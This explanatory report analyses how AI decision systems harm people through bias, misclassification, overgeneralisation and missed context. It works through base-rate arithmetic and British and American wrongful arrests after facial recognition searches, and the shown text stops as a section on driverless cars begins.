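# How AI decisions harm people: bias, misclassification, overgeneralisation and missed context

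## How an AI system reaches a decision, and four ways it goes wrong

Police forces, hospitals, employers, banks and welfare offices use machine-learning systems to help them decide whom to arrest, treat, hire, pay or investigate. Unlike an ordinary program, whose rules a programmer wrote, a machine-learning system follows rules that a training procedure extracted from past examples, and often nobody can state those rules in words. The person the system makes a decision about is called the decision subject, and is often not its user. When a recruiter uses a system to screen job applicants, for example, the applicants are the decision subjects.

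Some of the mistakes take years to correct. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that Michigan's MIDAS algorithm falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment-benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of the people flagged, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. A tenant-screening tool gave Davone Jackson a false arrest record. As a result, he lost out on low-income housing and lived in a motel room with his young daughter for most of a year.

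Errors like these fall into four broad classes: biased outputs, misclassification, overgeneralisation and failures of contextual understanding. They arise at different points between the data and the decision, so this section first traces one decision from start to finish.

### One decision from start to finish

A hypothetical bank wants to stop criminals from taking over its customers' accounts. Its training data is three years of account activity, with amounts, times, places and recipients. Each record needs a label, which is the answer the model learns to predict. Ideally the label would be "a criminal had control of this account", but nobody knows that for every account, so the bank uses a list of customers who reported fraud. Reported fraud is a proxy label, a measurable quantity that the model learns to predict in place of the one that matters. It leaves out every theft that the customer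 never noticed and includes some honest purchases that the customer forgot about.

A training procedure uses these records to fit a model, a mathematical function that turns an account's activity into a score, such as 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Engineers try several versions, keep the one that does best on records they held back, and use it on live accounts. The training data doesn't determine how high a score should be before the bank acts, so managers have to choose that threshold. Here they choose 0.8.

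An account that scores 0.83 goes to an analyst, who has a few hundred more in the queue and about a minute for each. The analyst can overrule the flag but usually doesn't, partly because of the long queue and partly because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. The bank then freezes the account, and the customer's rent payment bounces.

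Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, write this chain as a series of functions. Let X and Y be the features and labels one would ideally have, and X̂ and Ŷ the measured versions one actually has. The bank wants a function f from X to Y. Training gives it f̂, from X̂ to Ŷ. The decision d about a new case x̂ depends on the prediction, on any information z from outside the model, and on a function h, which stands for the people and procedures that turn a prediction into an action:

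d = h(f̂(x̂), z)

A model can predict Ŷ very accurately and still harm people, because Ŷ is a poor proxy for Y or because h does something that nobody tested.

This matters most when someone tries to repair a system. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague whose model rates female job candidates lower than men copies her by collecting more records of women, but his model doesn't improve. The smile detector had too little data on women, while the hiring model was trained on scores from human raters. More scores from the same source carry the same prejudice.

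### The four classes

Misclassification means putting a single case in the wrong category. A retired teacher buys a second-hand piano from a stranger at eleven at night, her account scores 0.83, and the bank freezes it, even though she is who she says she is. The mistake may originate in the data or the model, but it happens when the threshold turns her score into a category. A score of 0.83 can be reasonable for accounts like hers and still lead to the wrong decision about her, so even a well-built model will misclassify some people.

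An AI system's output is biased when its errors or disadvantages fall systematically on one group more than another. Suppose the bank wrongly freezes 3 in every 100 honest customers overall, but 12 in every 100 of those who send money to relatives abroad. For years its analysts had checked foreign transfers more closely and telephoned the senders, so they recorded more of those customers' frauds. This kind of bias enters through the data and the label. Suresh and Guttag describe the same mechanism in a factory, where monitoring one group of workers more closely turns up more errors in that group, which then seems to justify the closer monitoring. Managers and analysts can also add bias later, through the threshold or the review.

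Overgeneralisation means applying a learned pattern to places, people or times for which it does not hold. The bank buys a rural lender and runs its existing model on farmers' accounts. Its city customers almost never spent £40,000 in one afternoon, but farmers do it every spring when they buy machinery. This difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. The failure occurs at deployment, when somebody decides to use the model on the rural accounts. A trial on the rural lender's old records would have caught it.

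A failure of contextual understanding means judging a case without the surrounding facts that determine what it means. Suppose a man's account shows sudden flights, three hotel rooms and a large payment to a company he has never paid before. The company is a funeral director. His mother has died, and his branch manager knows this, but the model's input has no field for it. The bank introduces the failure when it chooses the model's inputs and can repeat it at review, where the analyst is the last person who could add the missing fact. An analyst with one minute and no access to the branch's notes won't find it.

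These classes overlap a good deal. Bias can show itself as unequal misclassification, as with the foreign transfers, where the bias is the gap between 12 wrong freezes and 3. Overgeneralisation can cause both bias and misclassification. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to train image classifiers, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a finding that a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the picture came from Pakistan or India than when it came from North America or Western Europe. The classifier applied a pattern too broadly, so it mislabelled individual pictures, and those errors were concentrated in certain countries.

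The four terms overlap partly because they refer to different kinds of things. Misclassification describes what happened in one case, and biased output describes a pattern across many cases. Overgeneralisation and missing context are closer to explanations. It is therefore usually a mistake to assign a real incident to only one of the four.

### Counting the errors

A system that sorts cases into two categories can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a case it flags but should not have, and a false negative is a case it should have flagged but missed. Suppose the bank has 100,000 customers and criminals have taken over 1% of the accounts. That 1% is the base rate, the share of all cases that have the property the system looks for. Suppose too that the system flags 90% of the stolen accounts and leaves 95% of the others unflagged.

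| | Stolen account | Sound account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (true positives) | 4,950 (false positives) | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives) | 94,050 (true negatives) | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Three ratios summarise the table, and Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues define them in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (2021):

- Sensitivity is the share of stolen accounts that the system flags: 900 out of 1,000, or 90%.
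- Specificity is the share of sound accounts that it leaves alone: 94,050 out of 99,000, or 95%.
- Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct: 900 out of 5,850, or about 15%.

So although the system seems to perform very well, about 85% of the people it flags have sound accounts. Sound accounts outnumber stolen ones 99 to 1, so the 5% of sound accounts it wrongly flags far outnumber the 90% of stolen accounts it catches. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this. The system classifies about 95% of all customers correctly, but a system that never flagged anybody would get 99% right.

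The general formula is

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With the bank's numbers, precision is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15.4%. If criminals had taken over 20% of the accounts, the same system would have a precision of about 82%.

A detector's precision in one setting therefore can't be assumed to hold in another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows this with one detector and three pools of data. In two of the pools, the base rates of the property were 100% and 82%, and the detector's precision was 1.00 and 0.91. Someone relying on the average of those two figures would have expected a precision of 0.955 in the third pool, where the base rate was 10.5%. The measured precision there was 0.183, and the formula predicted 0.177.

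People are bad at working out how likely a flag is to be correct, which matters when they are supposed to catch an AI system's mistakes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example of breast-cancer screening. With a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, only about 7% of women with one positive mammogram have cancer. A reviewer who neglects the base rate will treat a flag as near-proof. Published evaluations don't always help. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), major validation studies of the risk scores that courts use before trial typically report AUC, a measure of how well scores rank people across all possible thresholds. They rarely report precision, the share of "high-risk" flags that are correct, at the threshold in use, which a defendant with such a flag would want to know.

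Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Monaghan and colleagues illustrate this with PSA density, a measurement that helps doctors decide which men need a prostate biopsy. Among 2,162 men, a cut-off of 0.08 caught 98% of the significant cancers but correctly cleared only 16% of the men without one. Raising the cut-off to 0.15 cleared 57% of those men but caught only 72% of the significant cancers. The right cut-off depends on how bad a needless biopsy is compared with a missed cancer. Group fairness measures compare these same error rates between groups.

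When an organisation cares about only one kind of error, the other kind can become too common. Raji and colleagues describe how the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take their English exam for a British visa. The software classed 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39% as "questionable". The Home Office, which lacked the expertise to check the results, began cancelling visas. Experts later estimated the error rate at between 1% and 30%. About 12,500 people appealed against their immigration decisions and 3,600 won. The Home Office often cancelled a visa before anyone had checked the result, whereas a false positive in prostate screening leads to a biopsy, which can correct it.

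### Failures, harms and the published typologies

A failure is an error by the system, while a harm is a bad effect on a person, and either can happen without the other. If the analyst clears the piano buyer's account within a minute, the system has failed but nobody has suffered. When the bank correctly refuses a loan to someone who could never repay it, the applicant may be worse off even though the system made no mistake.

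Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, distinguish harms from wrongs. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, they treat a harm as a setback to someone's interests, which leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been. A wrong is unjust treatment. A false positive in cancer screening harms a patient, but it need not wrong the patient unless the doctors went against clinical evidence or best practice. That seems right, and it lets us say that a system harmed someone without implying that anybody is to blame. A known weakness of Feinberg's account is that a harm that prevents a greater one doesn't count as a harm, because the person ends up no worse off.

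Researchers commonly divide harms to groups into allocative and representational harms. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds resources or opportunities from a group, such as loans, jobs or medical care. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or leaves out a group. Suresh and Guttag's example is a search engine that shows more advertisements about criminal records when someone searches for African American names. The advertisements spread a stereotype, which is a representational harm even if no lender acts on it. If a lender then turns down applicants with such names, that is an allocative harm.

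*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides published typologies of AI incidents into those that classify why an incident occurred and those that classify what harm it caused. The four classes in this report describe why incidents occur, though no published typology uses exactly these four.

*Bias does not equal bias* summarises Friedman and Nissenbaum's classic 1996 typology, which gives three sources of bias in computer systems. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from a prejudiced individual, and roughly matches the biased data and labels at the bank. Technical bias comes from the constraints of the technology, as when a program for matching organ donors favours the patients who appear on the first screen. Emergent bias arises in use. Friedman and Nissenbaum's example is a medical expert system for AIDS patients that cannot take in new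 discoveries, which is overgeneralisation across time. The typology leaves out plain misclassification because they count only unfair and systematic discrimination as bias.

*Bias does not equal bias* argues that a system can be biased even when its predictions are accurate. In 2018 the Austrian public employment service announced a system to sort unemployed people by their predicted chances of finding work. Those with medium chances were to get full support, and those with low chances were to go to outside agencies. The entry "female" automatically lowered the score. If women in Austria really did have worse chances, for instance because employers discriminated, the prediction was accurate, but the system would still have moved some women out of full support because they were women. The paper calls this societal bias, and separates it from socio-technical bias, in which structural inequality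 makes the data misdescribe people. Better data can in principle repair socio-technical bias but not societal bias, because in that case the data are already correct. The definition of a biased output therefore has to mention disadvantage as well as error.

Raji and colleagues built a typology of causes from 283 incidents between 2012 and 2021, with four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, post-deployment failures and communication failures. Overgeneralisation fits well among the post-deployment failures, which include systems that break down outside the conditions they were developed in. Impossible tasks and communication failures fall largely outside this report's four classes. A program can't identify criminality from a face, however much data it has, so it makes little sense to ask which of its outputs are misclassified. When a vendor sells a product for a job it can't do,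 the failure begins with the vendor's claims.

Two further typologies sort harms. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) draws on a review of 172 papers and frameworks and lists five types. It keeps allocative and representational harm and adds quality-of-service harm (the system works worse for some groups), interpersonal harm and harm to social systems. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 1,500 recorded incidents and issues and lists nine types with 69 sub-categories. The types include financial, psychological, reputational and physical harm and loss of autonomy. The taxonomy also marks each harm as actual or potential.

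Neither list maps neatly onto the four classes, because one failure can cause several kinds of harm. Someone whose account is frozen can lose money, sleep and a landlord's trust. Shelby and colleagues also point out that typologies of failure often do little to help predict who or what will be harmed. For example, knowing that the bank's model overgeneralises to farmers isn't enough to work out which farmer will miss a loan payment.

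### What the person harmed can know

A failure is visible if the person harmed can know that they lost something, that an AI system was involved, and that the system made a mistake.

The idea has a precedent in the sociology of law. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) asked how an injury turns into a dispute. They began with injuries that people don't perceive, such as cancer in someone who lives downwind of a nuclear test site and doesn't know they are ill. For a dispute to develop, the person has to recognise the injury (naming), attribute it to somebody's fault (blaming) and ask for a remedy (claiming). Most injuries don't get past the early steps, and Felstiner and colleagues suspected that naming was the critical one. Shipyard workers had taken it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath, and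 asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they stopped taking it for granted. Knowing of the loss corresponds to naming. When an AI system contributed to the decision, blaming requires knowing both that the system was involved and that it made an error.

The bank's customers differ on all three. Someone with a frozen card knows about the loss within the hour. If the bank never offers someone a cheaper loan because a model scored them as a poor prospect, nothing alerts them to the loss. As for the system's involvement, people mostly know about the kinds of AI they can picture. NatCen, a British research organisation, reports that 93% of UK adults had heard of driverless cars and 90% had heard of facial recognition in policing. Only 24% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for loans, and 18% had heard of AI in welfare assessments.

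The hardest part is often finding out that the system made a mistake. Raji and colleagues describe how Idaho set out in 2011 to build a formula that would set Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Recipients could see that their allowances had suddenly dropped, but when the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho asked how the state had calculated the new limits, it was told that the method was a trade secret. Officials who heard appeals didn't help, because they thought they lacked the authority and expertise to question the result. Only a class action forced the state to disclose the formula, which revealed that its makers had discarded two-thirds of their records because of entry errors and data that made no sense. Bias is even harder for an affected person to detect. A customer who sends money abroad sees only one frozen account, while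 the difference between 12 in 100 and 3 in 100 is visible only in the bank's totals.

Sidhu and colleagues note that developers and the organisations that run a system may miss some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, and learn of them only if the people affected report them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, warns that reports therefore favour acute events that suit a lawsuit or a news story over harms that are slow, private or so ordinary that people no longer remark on them. A type of failure with few recorded incidents may be rare, or its victims may be unable to see it.

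## Police face searches that named the wrong person

When police have a picture of a suspect but no name, they can use facial recognition software to search a database of photographs for people who look similar. Police in Britain and the United States have arrested innocent people after such searches. Some of these people learned only later that they had come up in a face search, and others may never have found out.

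### How a one-to-many search works

Police call the picture of the unknown person the probe image. It's often a still from a security camera. The software compares it with the reference images in a database and gives each one a similarity score. It then returns the reference images with the highest scores as a candidate list. Police can limit the length of the list and set a minimum score for inclusion. An officer looks through the list and passes any likely name to the investigators.

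In Britain, police can search for a face in the Police National Database. It combines data from all 43 forces in England and Wales and several others, according to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. Its reference images are custody photographs, which police take after an arrest and often keep even if the person is never charged.

A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner makes one comparison. A police search makes millions, and each is another chance of a false match. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from the US government's measurement institute, gives the standard formula:

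FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

The false match rate (FMR) is the probability that pictures of two different people score above the threshold. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for somebody who isn't in the database that still return at least one candidate. In such a search, each comparison is correct with probability 1 − FMR, so the comparisons with all N reference images are correct with probability (1 − FMR)^N. If any comparison is wrong, at least one innocent person is on the list, so FPIR is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

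The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs. Suppose the software wrongly matches only one pair of strangers in 100 million. Then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − 0.00000001)^19,000,000 ≈ 0.17

About 17% of searches for a culprit who isn't in the database would list at least one innocent person. British police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. If the culprit were missing from the database in half of those searches, about 2,200 a month would return only innocent people.

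The formula doesn't hold for every algorithm. NIST cautions that a significant minority don't search by making N separate comparisons, and that some adjust their scores to keep the false positive rate the same whatever the database's size. For those, the only way to find the rate is to run searches and count the false positives.

### Testing the British algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports such a count for the algorithm behind the Police National Database. The algorithm is an older version of a product from the German company Cognitec. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, most from agencies for actors and extras and the rest police cadets. The laboratory mixed their pictures with about 180,000 real custody photographs, then ran 3,513 searches for people whose picture was in the database and 3,914 for people whose picture was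 not.

When the person was in the database, the algorithm's top match was correct in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. In two of the other three, the right person came second, and in the third the software couldn't process the picture.

Even software this good can list innocent people, because it ranks faces by similarity and some face is always the most similar. In this test it could return up to 200 candidates, and with no threshold it would return them whether or not the right person was in the database. If the culprit has never been arrested, every candidate is innocent, including the top one. Officers usually don't know whether the culprit is in the database, so the 3,510 successes are much less reassuring than they look.

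A search can return an empty list only if a threshold is set. The table gives the share of searches that found the right person, followed by the share of searches for someone who is not in the database that returned at least one false candidate.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
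| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Almost all the false positives for Black subjects were for women, whose rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. People under 42 also had far more false positives than older people. At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software found the right person in only 91.9% of all searches and 86.9% of searches for Black people.

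The gap between White and other subjects is much too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is less certain. Journalists have reported that false positives are almost 100 times as common for Black women as for White women, which matches the measured rates of 9.9% and 0.1%. But the sample contained 60 Black women, and the rate for White women is based on very few searches, so the true ratio could be considerably smaller or larger.

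These errors harm people in the database who resemble the person in the probe image, rather than that unknown person. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person police are searching for. The laboratory calculated which groups the false top candidates would come from, at a threshold of 0.7, if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. White men made up about 69% of the arrests it used but would be 29% of the false top candidates, while Asian men made up about 7% of the arrests and would be 27%. This bias makes innocent Asian and Black people more likely to be visited by police.

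The test was easier than police work in two respects. The photographs showed the face large and in focus, whereas a camera above a shop counter may record a blurred face from an angle. The database was also about a hundredth of the real one's size. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory measured a false positive rate of 0.2%. Under the formula, that implies a false match rate of roughly one in 90 million, close to the example above. If this algorithm scales as the formula predicts, the same threshold would give a false positive rate of about 19% on 19 million photographs. That is only a rough guide, since the real database has a different ethnic mix and the 0.2% is rounded.

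### The threshold police raised and then lowered

Police chiefs knew of the bias more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey reconstructed the events from internal documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In September 2024 the laboratory's findings reached the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained of getting fewer leads, because the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. A month later the council reversed the decision.

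It's hard to tell how much the drop from 56% to 14% hurt investigations, because the percentages count searches that returned anybody at all. The drop therefore includes both lost culprits and innocent people whom the software no longer listed. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the correct identifications. Blurred camera stills probably score lower even when they show the right person, so the real loss may have been much greater. To judge whether the change was a mistake, the council needed to know how many of the lost matches were correct, but the documents Wilding and Boffey describe don't include that figure. The complaint that a "once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit" doesn't show how many were correct either.

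Outsiders had no chance to object either. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data in Britain, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it heard of the bias only in late 2025, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office and the council have refused to disclose the threshold now in use.

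The Home Office has since bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, for a new national facial matching service. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the laboratory found a range of thresholds at which the Idemia algorithm identified everybody correctly and produced no false positives for any group. In early 2026 the Home Office still described the new service as under development, and police were still using an older version of the Cognitec algorithm. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec had since replaced the part that finds faces in a picture.

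A better algorithm would remove many false candidates and perhaps most of the bias. But it can't find a culprit who isn't in the database, and what happens to a false candidate still depends on the police.

### Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton. A face search had matched his custody photograph with footage of a man who had committed a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. Choudhury had never been there, and he offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. Police held him for nearly ten hours and released him at two in the morning.

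The software listed the wrong man, possibly because of bias. The burglar was also of south Asian heritage, and the laboratory found a high false positive rate for this kind of search. Thames Valley Police, the force investigating the burglary, admitted to Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". One case can't establish that bias caused the error, because even an unbiased algorithm will sometimes list the wrong person.

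The force denies that the arrest was unlawful and says it was based on the investigators' own visual comparison of Choudhury with the footage. If so, the investigators did it badly. Choudhury has a beard, and he told Wilding and Booth that the man in the footage was clean-shaven, looked about 18 and had a bigger nose and lighter skin. He also says the officers who came to interview him told him they already knew he wasn't the burglar from comparing the footage with his picture, which someone could have done just as carefully before sending police to his house.

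The process also failed him. His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out. They took no further action but kept the picture. They have now taken another, which the software could also wrongly match to a stranger. When he complained, an officer replied that facial recognition was already under review at a strategic level and that the case did not need to be passed on for wider learning. Whoever sets the software's match threshold may therefore never learn about his case.

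The software returned the kind of false match that anyone running 25,000 searches a month should expect, and the police arrested him because of it without checking where he had been.

### Angela Lipps

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, lost far more time, although the software may not have been wrong about her at all.

In the spring of 2025 a woman used a fake identity card to defraud banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had a similar case and ran the photograph on the fake card through their facial recognition software, which returned a social media picture of Lipps. Fargo detectives asked for the result and, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the surveillance pictures of the fraudster.

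The match suggested only that the card had Lipps's face on it, whereas a match with the surveillance pictures would have suggested that she was the woman in the bank. A criminal can put anybody's face on a fake card. If the fraudster had copied a picture of Lipps, the software matched the face correctly, but the detectives missed the context and took the match as evidence that she had been in the bank.

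West Fargo's detectives had the same match and didn't charge anyone, because they thought the evidence too weak. Fargo's sent the case to the prosecutor. The police timeline in Coen (2026), in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*, shows how long the mistake then lasted:

- 1 July 2025: The prosecutor issues charges, and a judge signs an arrest warrant and authorises extradition.
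- 14 July: Officers arrest Lipps in Tennessee.
- 30 October: She arrives at the jail in Fargo.
- 5 December: The prosecutor tells a Fargo detective that she is in custody. The police chief said this was the first his department knew of it.
- 12 December: Her lawyer tells the prosecutor about evidence that may clear her.
- 19 December: A detective interviews her.
- 23 December: Police and the prosecutor decide that the evidence against her isn't conclusive.

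She left jail on Christmas Eve, after more than five months. Her bank records had shown she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. According to her legal complaint, as summarised in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), she had never been to North Dakota before the arrest, and her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman on the surveillance video. By the time she got back, she had lost her home and her car.

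Fargo was responsible for only part of the delay. Tennessee held her for several months while it resolved alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated case. She then couldn't pay a $100,000 bond in North Dakota. But she wouldn't have been arrested on that warrant without the Fargo charges.

Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, initially defended the case by pointing out that a prosecutor and a judge had found probable cause, the level of suspicion that US law requires for an arrest. But they relied on the detectives' account of the evidence. Three sets of officials approved the arrest, and it seems none of them checked what picture the search had used. In March 2026 Zibolski acknowledged mistakes and banned his officers from using other departments' facial recognition. He apologised for the damage to public trust but did not apologise to Lipps. Lipps sued for $10 million in September.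 Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case.

### Automation bias and the contaminated line-up

British and American police both defend face searches by pointing out that a person checks the result. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that trained officers carefully review results before anyone acts on them. Choudhury's case suggests that this check is weaker than it sounds, for two separate reasons.

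Automation bias can lead an officer to explain away a beard or a tattoo that doesn't fit. Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists examples of mismatches from the United States. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect was not visibly pregnant. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man they were looking for.

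The other reason would apply even if officers were perfectly sceptical. The software listed the candidate because the two faces are similar, so an officer who compares them and finds them similar has mostly repeated the software's test. New evidence has to come from another source, such as fingerprints or proof of where the person was. We can't tell from the known arrests how much each reason contributes, because we don't know what the same officers would have done with a similar tip from a human informant.

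Witnesses have the same difficulty. In a photo line-up, a witness typically sees the suspect's picture among five "fillers", which are pictures of other people. If all six fit the description equally well, a witness who guesses will choose an innocent suspect about one time in six. But the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Minnesota points out that a suspect found by a face search probably looks more like the culprit than the fillers do. An honest witness will then tend to choose the lookalike. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups.

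Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. According to Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*, a face search using grainy surveillance footage returned Robert Dillon as a "93 percent match", and a restaurant employee then picked him out of a line-up. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) adds that an employee had described the culprit as a regular customer, and that a search of number-plate cameras had found no trace of Dillon's car near the restaurant. Police did not tell the court either fact when they asked for a warrant.

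A "93 percent match" is a similarity score, not a 93% chance of guilt. Each company chooses its own scale. The thresholds in the Idemia test ran from 3052 to 3981, while Cognitec's run from 0 to 1. The Florida system also uses Idemia algorithms, though not necessarily the version that did so well in Britain.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office defended the arrest of another man, Richardson, by saying that the victim had picked him from a line-up, Common Dreams reports. Richardson told Action News Jax that he had spent over 50 days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case. If the face search supplied his picture for the line-up, the victim's choice is much weaker confirmation than the sheriff's office suggests. Detroit has accepted this argument, and since a settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested, officers there may no longer seek a warrant based only on a face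 search and a line-up. Indiana has passed a similar law.

### What defendants and judges find out

By June 2026 the ACLU knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a false face recognition match. The ACLU campaigns against the technology and represents some of the victims, but it names the people and places, so others can check the list. The true number is almost certainly higher, because the count appears to miss a Kentucky man, Alain Vizcay Osorio. He isn't among the 14 people Yu and Wessler named in April, and Kentucky isn't on the ACLU's June list of states with known cases.

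An arrest can be added to the list only if somebody finds out that police used a face search. The Washington Post found that American police seldom tell the people they arrest that they used facial recognition, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 815* records false arrests across the country in which the defendants didn't know it had been used. Choudhury first thought that an officer had seen a "brown person with curly hair" and arrested the nearest one. He knew he had lost a night to somebody's mistake, but he didn't suspect that software was involved.

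Police sometimes know little about the face search that gave them a name. In 2019 and 2020 a woman impersonated bank customers in Maryland and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent her picture to a mailing list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through facial recognition and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that somebody had "recognized" Williams as a suspect in the first county's investigation, which made an anonymous search result look like an identification. Williams spent six months in jail, and Yu and Wessler report that the police never told the court about the face search when they applied for a warrant.

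Hiding a face search from a judge matters even when police have the right person, because the judge can't weigh evidence without knowing where it came from. The ACLU of Ohio makes this argument in the case of Qeyeon Tolbert. Cleveland police allegedly hid a face search when they applied for a search warrant in that murder investigation.

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, took a similar view in Osorio's case. A detective in the city of Florence had arrested Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, allegedly on a face match alone, and prosecutors dropped the charges once Osorio showed that he hadn't been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith held that the US Constitution forbids an arrest that rests only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw good reason to think that no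 judge would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing. Meredith let the lawsuit go ahead and, for now, denied the detective the immunity that often protects American officials from lawsuits. He didn't decide whether Osorio's account is true, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow the ruling.

### Face search as a source of leads

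Police argue that a match is only a lead. The NYPD's policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), describes the technology as valuable in combination with human analysis and further investigation. This argument has considerable merit. The British test shows that the software is excellent at finding people who are in the database, and Home Office tests in 2022 found that an upgrade had produced seven times as many correct matches. A lead also doesn't need high precision to be useful. A search that gives detectives ten names has helped them if one is a burglar they would never otherwise have found and they can rule out the other nine without arresting anybody. West Fargo's detectives treated their match as a lead, and it did Lipps no harm until Fargo police used it.

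It's difficult to say how often the searches go wrong. British police ran more than half a million between 2018 and 2024, and according to the documents Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from them by November 2025. That is weak evidence of safety, since a force can only report a wrongful arrest it has recognised. Choudhury's arrest came two months later, and in the same month South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man they had held for 13 hours after a facial recognition match. The American count of 15 doesn't give an error rate either, because it omits the number of searches and correct arrests.

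Many forces already had the rule that the police argument relies on, which weakens the argument. British guidance tells officers to treat a match as intelligence rather than fact. According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police had a policy that a match could not establish identity by itself. Such a rule works only if someone looks for evidence that doesn't depend on the face, and in these cases that evidence was readily available. Lipps had bank records, Choudhury had work meetings, and in Dillon's case the police had searched the number-plate cameras before they asked for the warrant.

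## Driverless cars that misread the road

A driverless car has to act on its own classifications within a second or two, usually with nobody to check them, whereas police have days to check a face match before they arrest anyone. Its decisions often affect people outside the car, such as a pedestrian crossing the road.

### From sensor to brakes

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, examined one of these cars in detail after it killed a pedestrian in 2018. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software, which Uber was testing, worked in four steps:

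1. Detection: Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) pick up an object, and the software works out its speed and heading.
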